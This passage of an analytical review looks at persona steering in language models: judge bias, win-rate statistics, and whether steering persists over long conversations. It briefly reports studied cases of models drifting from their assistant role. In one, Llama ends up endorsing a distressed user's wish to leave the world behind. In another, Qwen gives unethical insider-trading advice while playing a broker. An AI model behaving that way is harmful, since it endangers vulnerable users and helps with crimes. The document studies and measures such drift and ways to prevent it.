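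The controller also differs between models, because each model chooses its own steering coefficients. When a model sets every coefficient to zero, both replies come from the same unsteered model, and an unbiased judge would choose each about half the time. If a share *z* of the scenarios receive no steering and the steered reply wins a fraction *w* of the rest, then

*W* = 0.5*z* + *w*(1 − *z*)

If a model steered 60 percent of scenarios, won 90 percent of those and won half of the rest, its overall win rate would be only 74 percent. Ministral's result is close to that, so its vectors may work well but its controller may use them too rarely. Feng and colleagues don't report how often each model steered or how large its coefficients were.

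Feng and colleagues report a search for the best layer only in Qwen2.5-7B, so some of the differences in the table could also come from steering the other models at less suitable layers. They name Qwen2.5-7B as the model they used for vector extraction, but they presumably extracted new vectors for the others, because a vector from it would not fit models whose activations have a different length.

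### Comparing two configurations

The controller's design choices usually changed the win rate by only one to three points. Differences this small are common in research that relies on model judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) collected 53 published win-rate comparisons and found that 70 percent of the claimed improvements were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably. The median improvement was about 7 points.

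A paired test can make such comparisons more precise, because both configurations face the same scenarios. Some scenes are easy for any steered model to win and others are hard, and this variation cancels out when we compare the results scene by scene. Only the scenarios in which the two configurations got different results matter. If the first configuration alone won *b* of them and the second alone won *c*, the difference in win rate is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

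SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

The controller that read the whole conversation scored 2.5 points lower than the default, a difference of 20 scenarios. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

| Only the default won | Only the other version won | Difference | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 2.5 points | 0.7 points | 3.7 |
| 110 | 90 | 2.5 points | 1.8 points | 1.4 |

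Reading the whole conversation almost certainly hurts in the first case, but the difference could easily be chance in the second. The published win rates are the same in both, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth. If they relied on the unpaired standard error of 1.9 points, they would miss a real effect in the first case.

The formula still treats scenarios as independent, so Miller applies the same clustering correction to the paired differences to account for the shared personas. Running the default configuration twice with different random seeds would be a separate check. If two runs of the same controller often differed by two points, a two-point gap between two designs would be weak evidence of a real difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test of this kind, where the true difference is zero. Feng and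 colleagues list a single random seed, 42.

### What the vanilla model knew

A win over the vanilla model would be less impressive if only the steered model had been given the expected emotion. Feng and colleagues don't print the prompt that produced the replies, so this can't be ruled out, but their other prompts suggest that neither model received the emotion as a separate instruction. The controller's prompt has slots for the persona and the current input but not for the expected emotion, which appears in the judge's prompt. Both models could probably infer the emotion anyway, since scenes like Marcus's make it obvious.

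The two models therefore probably had the same facts, but only the steered one analysed the scene first. A better experiment would include versions that separate this analysis from the vectors:

| Version | Analyses the scene first? | How the result affects the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | No | No adjustment |
| Prompted | Yes | A sentence in the prompt, such as "less organised than usual" |
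| Steered | Yes | Trait vectors |
| Mismatched | Yes, but for a different scene | Trait vectors |

Comparing the vanilla and prompted versions would show what the analysis contributes. Comparing the prompted and steered versions would show whether vectors make the same adjustments better than words do. The mismatched version would use coefficients predicted for another scene, to test whether the steering needs to fit the current one. If the mismatched version also beat the vanilla model easily, much of the benefit would come from any push away from the model's composed default.

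We can't predict the outcome of steering against prompting from the present results. Suppose the prompted version beat the vanilla one in 80 percent of scenarios. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a common way of turning paired comparisons into strengths, the odds that steering beats prompting would be

(83.4/16.6) / (80/20) ≈ 1.26

This corresponds to a 56 percent win rate, so a large lead over the vanilla model could shrink to a small one. Real preferences may not follow the model behind this estimate, so the judge should compare the steered and prompted replies directly.

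An opponent prompted to show the target traits could be much stronger than Persona-Evolve's vanilla model. *DIAL* (2026) measured how well prompts alone produce seven traits, including humour, apathy and impoliteness, in two of the models from Persona-Evolve. The average trait score rose from 15.2 to 71.6 out of 100 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 15.5 to 91.9 in Llama-3.1-8B, while coherence fell by 7 and 10 points respectively. However, the unprompted models in that test were weaker opponents than the vanilla model, which has a persona prompt.

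The scores for individual traits suggest that vectors could have a real advantage over prompting in Qwen2.5-7B, but little or none in Llama-3.1-8B. Prompting raised impoliteness to only 22.5 in Qwen, compared with 75.2 in Llama, and apathy to 54.8, compared with 80.4. A Qwen model may therefore stay polite even when the prompt tells it to be curt, and Marcus and Elena needed something close to curtness. However, the vectors' win rates against the vanilla models are almost the same in Qwen and Llama.

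Other studies, including Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison at equal coherence, also suggest that prompting can compete with steering. *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* compared methods for inducing Big Five traits in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Prompting with examples worked well with little loss of ability, while steering was competitive and easy to adjust during use. Neither study used scenes that require a different mood at every turn, where a controller can help most.

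### Early and late scenarios

Feng and colleagues report win rates only for all eight positions combined, so 83.4 percent could mean the same rate at every position or a steady fall from 95 percent at the first to 71.8 percent at the last.

The benchmark is large enough to detect a decline of that size. Each position has 100 scenarios, one from each dialogue, so a win rate of 83.4 percent at a single position has a margin of error of about ±7.3 points. Fitting a line through all eight positions is more precise. If the verdicts were independent, a total decline of about 8 points would be statistically significant. Differences between personas would have little effect on the estimated decline, because every persona contributes one scenario to every position.

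However, the win rate could be lower at the end even if steering hadn't weakened. The instructions for writing the storylines give three sample sequences of emotions, which end in "optimistic", "determined" and "hopeful". If many of the actual storylines also end well, the vanilla model's calm, friendly manner will suit the last scenes better than the earlier ones, so its replies will win more often.

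Researchers could allow for this by comparing scenes with the same expected emotion at different positions. A more direct test would be to run each final scenario twice, once after the seven earlier exchanges and once on its own. The scene, persona and expected emotion would be identical, so apart from random variation, any difference in the win rate would come from the earlier exchanges.

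## How far the model judges can be trusted

Every win rate on Persona-Evolve depends on GPT-4.1-mini choosing the reply a careful human reader would choose. Feng and colleagues checked this judge twice and got good results both times, but neither check had it choose between two replies.

### The two checks

As a check, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro rescored the answers from the dose-response test. Each judge's scores were averaged for each of the ten traits at each of four steering strengths, giving 40 averages per judge. The three judges' averages were never more than 3.4 points apart on the 100-point scale, so the trait scores don't depend on a quirk of one company's model. However, averages can match even when judges disagree about individual answers, and all three judges used the same scoring instructions, so a mistake in those instructions would affect them all.

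For the other check, three experts with PhDs in AI and sociology rated 200 answers to the rewritten Big Five questionnaire from 1 to 5, without knowing how strongly the researchers had steered each answer. GPT-4.1-mini's ratings correlated with the experts' average ratings at 0.88 to 0.94, depending on the trait, with a mean correlation of 0.91. Its overall mean rating was 3.28, compared with 3.29 for the experts.

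This is good evidence that GPT-4.1-mini can tell how strongly an answer shows a trait. But the sample made the task fairly easy, because the steering coefficients ran from −1 to 2 and the answers differed widely. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of *s* and the judge makes independent errors with a standard deviation of *e*, the correlation is

*r* = *s* / √(*s*² + *e*²)

With *s* = 1.3 and *e* = 0.6, *r* is 0.91. If the answers were more alike and *s* fell to 0.4, *r* would be only 0.55, even if the judge made the same errors. Each trait's correlation comes from just 20 answers, so a value of 0.91 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.78 to 0.96. Feng and colleagues don't report how closely the three experts agreed.

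| | Three-judge check | Human check | Persona-Evolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Answers to isolated trait questions | 200 answers to the rewritten questionnaire | 800 pairs of replies in character |
| Task | Score one trait from 0 to 100 | Score one trait from 1 to 5 | Choose the better reply on five criteria |
| Compared with | Claude and Gemini | Three experts and Claude | No other judge or human |

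The checks support the trait scores, but they support the win rates only indirectly, because a judge that scores nervousness well may still pick the worse of two replies in which Marcus declines an invitation.

### Labels in the judge's prompt

The prompt in the paper's appendix labels the two replies "Response A (Steered)" and "Response B (Non-steered)", and repeats these labels in the instructions for choosing. It also gives the aim as finding which reply "better embodies a specific persona". A judge could easily infer that the researchers adjusted the steered reply to fit the persona. It could also interpret "steered" as tampered with, so the direction of any bias isn't obvious.

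The paper does not mention hiding the labels or swapping the order of the replies, and its printed template puts the steered reply in a fixed place. The program that ran the comparisons may still have done either, but checking this would require its code.

Labels naming the model that wrote a text can strongly affect model judges. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write a blog post on ten topics, then had all three choose the best post on each topic. Claude chose its own posts 46.7 percent of the time without labels, 60 percent with correct labels, and 18.5 percent when its posts were labelled as Gemini's. Across the experiment, false labels moved votes for the best post by up to 50 points, but moved ratings of qualities such as coherence by at most 12.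 Persona-Evolve relies on choices, which the labels affected more than ratings. Ten topics are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each select 20 story elements from a list of 200. The same models rated the selections from 1 to 7. Telling a judge that a selection was its own, rather than another model's, raised average ratings by 0.29 to 0.57 points, regardless of which model had made it.

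Neither study tested the word "steered", so neither gives a figure for Persona-Evolve. The effect may also differ between texts. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that filenames hinting at a text's author had a small, consistent effect on model judges and often a larger one that varied with context. Labels could therefore change many individual verdicts but have little effect on the overall win rate.

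### The order of the replies

The order of the answers can influence a judge even without labels. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), three models compared 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Reversing the order made 25 to 76 percent of verdicts inconsistent, depending on the model. The effect isn't always so large. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), a judge ranked five replies at a time, and the reply in each position ranked first between 17.9 and 22.4 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected without bias.

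There is little evidence on whether answer order biases Persona-Evolve's judge, GPT-4.1-mini. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, it preferred the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which could easily be chance. The related GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of the 29. But on a different task in *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favored the second answer, choosing it consistently in 273 of the 329 pairs where the order affected its verdict. A bias measured on one task may therefore not hold on another, even for the same model.

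The insightfulness results show that GPT-4.1-mini didn't pick the first reply every time. With Qwen3-4B, it was evenly split on insightfulness but overwhelmingly chose the first reply overall. A strong habit of picking the first reply should have affected both results. The judge could still have a weaker habit, or a label bias that affects only some criteria, since the word "steered" suggests something about personality but not about depth of reasoning.

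Suppose that order and labels together make the judge choose the first reply 60 or 70 percent of the time when two replies are equally good. Under the Bradley–Terry model, we can remove this bias by dividing the observed odds of choosing the first reply by 60/40 or 70/30, respectively.

| Model | Reported overall win rate | Corrected for a 60% bias | Corrected for a 70% bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 86.8 | 80.9 |
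| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.4 | 77.0 | 68.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 73.2 | 64.6 | 53.9 |

A 70 percent bias would leave Ministral's result close to a tie but would not erase the lead of the other two. This calculation treats every pair as equally close. Order matters most when answers are similar in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), so the same bias would change fewer verdicts if most pairs had a clear winner.

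### Measuring both biases

Researchers could measure the two biases by having the model judge every pair in both orders, with no labels, correct labels and reversed labels. Suppose the unlabelled steered reply wins 80 percent of comparisons when it comes first and 70 percent when it comes second. Its win rate without order bias is then about 75 percent, and the order shifts that rate by 5 points either way. If its average over both orders is 81 percent with correct labels and 69 percent with reversed ones, the labels shift the rate by 6 points either way.

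Swapping the order of the replies without hiding their labels would not be enough, because the word "steered" would move with the reply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends counting a pair as a tie when the judge changes its verdict after a swap, and asking for a detailed rationale before the verdict. Persona-Evolve's prompt puts the reasoning last, so the judge has already written its choices by the time it explains them.

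### One model as writer and judge

GPT-4.1-mini wrote the scenarios and expected responses and judged the replies. It wrote neither of the two replies, which reduces the usual worry that a model will favour its own writing. Self-preference may also be weaker than it looks. When Chae and colleagues hid the source of each selection, seven of their ten judges rated their own selections higher on average. This preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for quality and strictness and excluded two judges that gave one of two adjacent scores at least 81 percent of the time.

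A more serious problem is that GPT-4.1-mini both described the expected style and judged which reply came closest to it, so the same bias about how people express emotions could affect both steps. For example, it might describe overwhelmed people as listing their troubles at length, then prefer a reply that does so over the "Can't talk, try me Sunday" that a real food truck owner with a long queue might give. Using a judge from another company would only partly solve this, because the expected style in the prompt would still come from GPT-4.1-mini. It would be better to have people write the expected responses for some scenarios and see whether the verdicts change.

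Feng and colleagues also used the same judge, GPT-4.1-mini, when designing the method. They selected the steering layer using its trait scores, and they compared the controller's settings using its verdicts on the same 800 scenarios that produced the main results. If they chose the default settings after seeing those verdicts, the 83.4 percent is slightly inflated. Most alternative settings scored only one to three points lower, so any inflation could not explain much of the lead over the vanilla model.

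*Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which judges favour models trained on text from models related to the judge. By its measure, this bias averaged 8.9 percent when the text came from the same series of models as the judge and 2.8 percent when it came from a different series. Persona-Evolve involves no training on GPT-4.1-mini's text, so these figures don't apply to it, but they are a reason to choose a second judge from another family.

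### Can models judge role-play?

To judge whether a line suits a character, a reader has to understand what it reveals about the speaker. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can do this, using two-turn excerpts from English novels, Chinese screenplays, and videos in which experts explain a subject to people of different ages. The model is told who speaks first and has to identify the second speaker from four or five candidates, using a profile of each. For the novels and screenplays, the researchers chose wrong candidates whose profiles resembled the right one's.

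The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the speaker correctly 68.8 percent of the time, and most others scored between 40 and 60 percent. Twenty university students averaged 90.8 percent. In one excerpt, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and the reply addresses Harry by name. A later version of Gemini gave Hermione a 75 percent chance of being the speaker and Ron 10 percent, because the measured tone seemed more like hers.

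The 22-point gap is not a clean comparison between models and people, because the two groups answered different sets of questions. Zhou and colleagues made the benchmark hard for models by removing every question on which the model Qwen-max gave the right answer more than 50 percent confidence, which left about 28,600 of over 110,000. Each student answered 50 questions that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had confidently got wrong. Zhou and colleagues consider this a conservative choice, since the students did well even on questions that a strong model got wrong. But questions that are hard for a model aren't necessarily hard for people, and the students' accuracy on the whole benchmark is unknown.

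The test also requires telling characters apart, which Persona-Evolve's judge doesn't need to do because its prompt names the character. A judge could confuse Ron with Hermione and still tell a frazzled reply from a calm one. The Harry Potter error is still relevant, because Zhou and colleagues suspect that models give too much weight to surface style and too little to what the speaker is trying to do. Steering changed Marcus's style far more than his decision, so a judge with this weakness would probably overrate the improvement. Newer models may not have this weakness, but GPT-4.1-mini is a small model from 2025.

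Asking the same judge repeatedly would not fix such an error. Zhou and colleagues took a majority vote over three or five answers from the same judge, and accuracy hardly changed. Repetition reduces random errors, but not sensitivity to the prompt. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. Each case compared two answers of about equal quality, so Persona-Evolve's verdicts may be more stable.

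### Judging whole dialogues

A model judging a long dialogue also has to find the relevant lines and keep track of them. Shi and colleagues have three models score each complete PersonaArena scene on eight criteria and average the scores. If the scores for a criterion differ widely, each model justifies its score in writing with excerpts from the dialogue, and GPT-4o-mini sets the final score based on these justifications.

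Requiring excerpts is useful because a person can then check whether the character said the line and whether it supports the score. However, the procedure starts only when the judges disagree. If all three overlook the same contradiction, their average looks reliable and nothing triggers a review. Agreement between models therefore can't replace a comparison with human ratings. The uneven agreement between judge and human rater in *Persistent Personas?* also suggests that a judge that matches people on one metric may not match them on another.

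### A validation plan for a dialogue metric

Suppose researchers want to know whether GPT-4.1-mini can judge which of two replies better keeps a character consistent with the earlier conversation. They could proceed as follows:

1. Draw one early and one late scenario from each of the 100 dialogues, which gives 200 pairs of replies. This also shows whether the judge gets worse as the dialogue grows.
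2. Show three people each pair with the persona and all earlier turns. Hide which reply is steered, and randomise the order separately for each person. At three minutes per pair, the 600 judgements would take 30 hours.
3. Give the judge the same material without labels, 11 times in each order, the number of repeats that *The Coin Flip Judge?* found sufficient on average. This makes 4,400 calls.
4. Compare the judge's majority verdict with the human majority. If the judge's verdict changes with the order, record that separately.

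The table shows an invented set of results.

| | Judge chose steered | Judge chose vanilla | Verdict changed with order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People preferred steered | 129 | 9 | 12 | 150 |
| People preferred vanilla | 19 | 25 | 6 | 50 |
| Total | 148 | 34 | 18 | 200 |

The judge agrees with people on 154 of the 200 pairs, or 77 percent. That sounds respectable, but a judge that always chose the steered reply would reach 75 percent without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

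κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often people and the judge choose each option. In this example, *p*ₑ is (148 × 150 + 34 × 50)/200², or about 0.60, and κ is 0.43. The judge that always chose the steered reply would have a κ of 0.

The rows show that the judge favors steered replies, a bias that κ does not measure. The judge agrees with people on 86 percent of the pairs where they preferred the steered reply, but on only half of those where they preferred the vanilla one. Researchers could use these two rates to correct the win rate for all 800 scenarios. *DIAL* describes a more elaborate correction that first estimates the order effects of several judges, then aligns the result with a limited number of human comparisons.

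With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about ±6 points for overall agreement and ±0.15 for κ. The 50 percent figure is less certain, at ±14 points, because it comes from only 50 pairs. The researchers could narrow that margin by including more pairs in which the judge chose the vanilla reply, then weighting the results back to their true proportions.

Whether a κ of 0.43 is good enough depends on how well people agree with each other. *The Coin Flip Judge?* cites a survey that found values of 0.3 to 0.6 for subjective ratings of generated text. The fairest comparison is between the judge's average κ with each rater and the raters' average κ with one another. If the two are similar, the judge is about as useful as another human rater.

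For contradictions, researchers can also create pairs with a known answer. They could copy 50 late replies and change one detail in each copy, for example so that Marcus mentions his staff after saying he works alone. The judge should choose the unaltered reply. Choosing it in 45 of 50 cases would mean 90 percent accuracy, with an interval of about 79 to 96 percent. As a control, researchers could repeat the test without the earlier turns, since the judge should then be right only about half the time.

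## Whether steering lasts through long conversations

Steering acts on every token the model generates, so a steered trait might outlast a prompted one. But each steered reply becomes part of the context for the next one, so the trait could fade, hold steady or build up even if the steering coefficient stays constant.

### How steering carries over between turns

One way a personality can persist is through the text of the conversation. A language model continues whatever it reads, so after three replies in which Marcus complains about his generator, a fourth complaint is likely even without steering. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* shows how much text alone can change a model's behavior. In its 20-turn debates, two copies of the same model ended up in a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. When different models debated, GPT-4.1 nano readily adopted its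 partner's style, while Claude Haiku changed little and strongly influenced its partners.

Steering can also persist through the key-value cache. At each layer, the model computes a key for every token, which helps determine how relevant that token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information it passes on. Programs usually store these keys and values because recomputing them for every new token would be slow. If a researcher steers the model at layer 20, the layers above it compute their keys and values from altered activations, so a program that keeps the cache between turns also keeps traces of the steering. If the program discards the cache and processes the old replies again without steering, the trait carries forward only through their words.

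Either route could strengthen a trait over time. Suppose steering directly raises a trait score by *s* points at each turn, and a share ρ of the previous turn's increase carries over. The total increase at turn *t* is

*y*ₜ = *s* + ρ*y*ₜ₋₁

With *s* = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the increase is 20 points at the first turn, then 30, then 35, and it levels off at *s*/(1 − ρ) = 40. A coefficient chosen on single questions would then have twice the intended effect later in the conversation. With ρ = 0.9, the limit would be 200 points on a 100-point scale, and the text would presumably become incoherent long before the increase got that large. These figures are invented, but they show why a dose-response test on isolated questions may not predict a coefficient's effect in a dialogue.

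The text often breaks down into repetition. Steering makes certain words more likely, the model writes them, and their presence in the text makes them more likely still. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a similar problem within a single response, where small changes add up across layers and tokens into "oversteering". Its method instead alters the stored keys and values only once, after the model has read the prompt. This avoids repeated interventions, but in a long conversation a single edit may lose influence, as a prompt does, because more and more unaltered text follows it.

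The cache also matters for Persona-Flow, which sets new coefficients at every turn. If the program kept the cache, the steering applied during Marcus's bad moment would still have some effect after the coefficients returned to zero. This might give the controller a little of the memory it lacks, or it might interfere with the next adjustment.

### Removing what a vector shares with other concepts

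Anything unwanted in a trait vector enters the text at every token, so a long conversation gives it many chances to do damage. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, try to remove the unwanted part before steering. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), needs examples of several concepts, such as all the Big Five traits, and works as follows:

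1. It averages the activations for each concept, then averages those averages to get a grand mean. The displacement of the target concept *t* from the grand mean is δₜ.
2. For each concept *c*, it computes a scatter matrix *S*_c, which records how far that concept's activations lie from the grand mean in every direction.
3. It subtracts the average scatter of the other concepts from that of the target.
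4. It keeps the *k* directions in which the result is largest and projects δₜ onto them.

If there are *n* other concepts, the third step gives

*A*ₜ = *S*ₜ − (*r*/*n*) Σ *S*_c

The sum runs over the other concepts, and *r* sets how heavily the method penalises variation in them. The steering vector is *v* = *WW*ᵀδₜ, where the columns of *W* are the leading eigenvectors of *A*ₜ.

In this example, each activation has two numbers, the first reflecting the target trait and the second reflecting the length of the answer. The outgoing answers are long, so δ = (3, 2), and each number has a variance of 1 among these answers. Their scatter matrix has 10 and 5 on the diagonal and 6 elsewhere. Across the other concepts, the average scatter is 1 for the first number and 12 for length. With *r* = 1, the leading eigenvector of the difference points along (3, 1), and projecting δ onto it gives (3.3, 1.1).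 This reduces the length component from two thirds of the trait component to one third. With *r* = 3, it would shrink to about 15 percent.

Xenos and colleagues tested this idea by deliberately biasing the training data. For ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark of mostly topical concepts, they drew about 90 percent of the examples from one subject area. A vector made without the projection pointed largely towards that subject, with a cosine of 0.85, and its score fell by 46 percent. The CCS vector had a cosine of 0.07, and its score fell by only 12 percent. *Steering at the Source* (2026) likewise argues that vectors added to the residual stream inevitably carry noise unrelated to the persona, because the stream collects the output of every earlier layer. Its method looks for the attention heads that produce the persona and intervenes there.

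For the Big Five traits, Xenos and colleagues derived their vectors from the dialogues in *BIG5-CHAT* and tested them on the questions from PersonalityBench. The table gives average trait scores out of 100. Linear-AcT is a competing method that rescales each number in the activation at several layers.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 66.9 | 67.7 | 60.7 |
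| Short prompt | 75.2 | 85.8 | 70.4 |
| Difference of means | 75.2 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| Linear-AcT | 82.9 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| CCS | 83.1 | 86.3 | 82.4 |

CCS outperformed the prompt on all three models, though by only half a point on Qwen. The prompt was a weak baseline: a single sentence asking the model to focus on incorporating the trait, far less detailed than the descriptions in P². The test also covered only the high pole of each trait, and chat models already tend toward that pole on four of the five traits.

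The comparison also depends on how much loss of quality is acceptable. Each score is the highest trait score a method reached while fluency and adherence to the task both stayed above 85 out of 100. At that threshold, CCS raised the Big Five scores by an average of 29 percent over the unsteered models, compared with 18 percent for the difference of means. When Xenos and colleagues raised the threshold to 90, the gains were 17 percent for CCS, 18 percent for the difference of means and 25 percent for Linear-AcT. CCS therefore loses its lead on personality at the strictest setting, although Xenos and colleagues describe the lead as robust to the threshold.

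### Twenty turns of constant steering

Xenos and colleagues then tested whether the effect lasts by steering Qwen3-8B through 20-turn conversations. They used a fixed series of follow-up messages that referred back to earlier answers without naming a subject. Each method had 30 conversations, six for each of five concepts, none of which is a personality trait: textures, pharmaceutical regulation, negative art criticism, mathematics, and islands and other places. A model judge rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, and a rating of 1 was enough to pass. The table compares the percentage of replies that passed in the first three turns and the last three.

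| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| Linear-AcT | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| Difference of means | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| Unsteered | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

The text stayed fluent with the prompt, but the concept faded. Difference-of-means steering, the kind that Feng and colleagues use, held the concept at about 50 percent, but the text lost its fluency. CCS had a milder version of the same problem, since its whole decline came from fluency. A test that scored only the concept would have shown no decline in either steering method.

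CCS finished 9 points ahead of the prompt, but this lead is uncertain. Each final percentage is based on 90 replies, so the difference has a standard error of 6.4 points, even before accounting for the similarity of replies from the same conversation. The prompt's 20-point decline is better established. The fluency ratings are also less reliable than the concept ratings. In a separate study with 23 human raters, the judge's fluency ratings correlated with theirs at only 0.19, partly because people gave most replies full marks. A fall in fluency from 65 to 13 percent probably reflects real damage, but human readers may judge a fall from 98 to 83 differently.

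The judge did not rate relevance to the user's message after the opening turn, so a model that mentioned islands in every answer, relevant or not, could pass all 20 turns.

Xenos and colleagues blame the collapse of ordinary steering on repetition loops, which arose while the program kept the cache. They did not repeat the test with a cleared cache, so the cache may not be responsible. Loops are also more likely when a model always picks its most likely next token with no penalty for repetition, as this one did, and when steering is extremely strong, as it may have been here. In the single-turn experiments on the same model, tuning set the strength of difference-of-means steering to 0.9 or 1 for four of these five concepts, which makes the added vector about as long as the activation. For CCS, the strength was 0.5 to 0.7. If the long conversations used similar settings, a lower coefficient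 might have lasted better, but the concept would have been weaker.

Researchers could separate the text's influence from the cache's by steering the final reply the same way each time and varying only what comes before it.

| Earlier replies | Stored keys and values | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Written with steering | Computed with steering | Text and cache |
| Written with steering | Recomputed without steering | Text only |
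| Written without steering | Recomputed with steering | Cache only |
| Written without steering | Computed without steering | Neither |

If fluency recovered in the second row, clearing the cache between turns would be a simple fix. Otherwise, the model would be imitating its own damaged text, and the program would need to reduce the steering strength as the conversation grew. Xenos and colleagues suggest that gradually reducing the strength might help in conversations longer than 20 turns.

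### Drift measured inside the model

Steering can counteract drift only if the drift moves activations in a direction that researchers can identify. *The Assistant Axis* finds one such direction in three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the mean of these role averages from the average for the model's default assistant. The resulting axis runs from ordinary assistant behaviour to theatrical or otherworldly characters.

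They tracked each model's position on this axis through conversations of up to 15 turns with a simulated user. Conversations about coding and writing kept the model close to its default. Discussions of the model's own nature and therapy-like conversations moved it far away. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began by telling a distressed user that its goal was to help, and ended by endorsing the user's wish to leave the world behind.

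This drift depended more on the subject than on the number of turns. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 percent of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Drift can also reverse quickly when the subject changes. In another case, the researchers told Qwen 3 32B to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it gave unethical advice for several turns. After a series of requests for ordinary explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's range. It then refused half the time when the user asked how to get a fake passport.

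The broker case is closer to Marcus than the therapy cases are, because the model left an assigned character and returned to its default. It also fits the finding in *Persistent Personas?* that a persona fades faster during ordinary tasks than during interviews about the character. If the latest message matters this much, a controller that reads only the current turn, as Persona-Flow does, uses the most informative part of the conversation. However, the latest message also reflects earlier messages, so the regression cannot show that the history is irrelevant.

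### Why a character gives way to the assistant

Li and colleagues reported drift within eight rounds in 2024 and suspected that the model pays less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grows. A 500-token persona prompt makes up half of the context when the conversation is also 500 tokens long, but only 5 percent when the conversation reaches 9,500 tokens. Models do not spread their attention evenly, so attention to the prompt could fall more slowly or more quickly than the prompt's share of the context.

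*Tracing the Persona Circuit*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, attributes drift more to competition with the default assistant. It describes a model that detects cues about the requested character, combines them into a stable signal, and converts that signal into words. Drift often occurs when the character signal is present in the activations but too weak to override the default assistant behavior. A small, targeted boost to the signal made characters more consistent in long conversations and largely preserved the model's general reasoning.

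The two explanations are compatible, since fading attention to the prompt could weaken the signal. But if the signal is too weak from the start, the model could break character even in a short conversation, as early as the second reply, and the remedy would be stronger steering throughout. If the problem is fading attention, the steering should instead get stronger as the conversation gets longer.

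*Many Are My Names* (2026) may help explain why the default is so persistent. It splits a model's activations into features that people can interpret more easily. In all four role-play personas it examined, the model kept a substantial core of assistant features, including those linked to offering help, reassuring the user and inviting further questions. Characters in stories did not share these traits. Marcus's unsteered reply, with its courteous list of the benefits of joining the association, seems to reflect this core. An easy experiment would be to ask the model to write a story in which Marcus answers the invitation, instead of asking it to be Marcus.

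Models don't always lose their character over time. In *ANIMASK* (2026), six models replayed whole stories with explicit persona prompts, and their scores for the character's knowledge, relationships and traits averaged between 87 and 96 out of 100. The typical run showed no decline. Without the persona prompt, the models first inferred the character from the story so far, then gradually lost it. Story scenes may reinforce a character in a way that a customer's request for a recipe does not. The study also excluded the 17 to 34 percent of characters, depending on the model, whose persona failed a check for its presence. If the scores leave those characters out, they overstate how steady the models were.

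### Capping activations

*The Assistant Axis* also tests a form of steering that may be less prone to building up. Instead of adding a vector at every token, the program checks how far the activation extends along the axis and intervenes only if it falls short of a minimum τ:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the activation's position along it. The researchers call this method activation capping. The table compares it with adding a vector, using two-dimensional activations with *v* = (1, 0) and τ = 4.

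| Original activation | After adding 3*v* | After capping at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 2) | (9, 2) | (6, 2) |
| (3, 2) | (6, 2) | (4, 2) |
| (1, 2) | (4, 2) | (4, 2) |

Adding the vector moves every activation by the same amount, including the first, which already met the minimum. Capping leaves the first unchanged and moves each of the others just far enough to reach the minimum. If earlier steered replies already keep the model above the minimum, capping makes no further change, which weakens the feedback in the earlier formula.

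The researchers set the minimum near the assistant's typical position and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent on prompts that assign a malicious persona, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. But each of these prompts contains a single question. The evidence from long conversations is a handful of cases that the researchers replayed with the same user messages. With capping, Llama recognised the distressed user's suicidal thoughts and suggested contacting other people.

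Capping along this axis would be wrong for Marcus, because it holds the model to the manner he is supposed to leave behind. But the same formula can be applied to any vector. A minimum on the nervous vector could stop him from sliding back into composure, and a maximum, which the researchers get by replacing min with max in the formula, could stop him from becoming a caricature. Both limits would have to change with the scene, or he could never relax. The study tested capping only on the Assistant Axis, so it is unknown whether capping would keep a Big Five trait steady.

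### Reminders in the prompt

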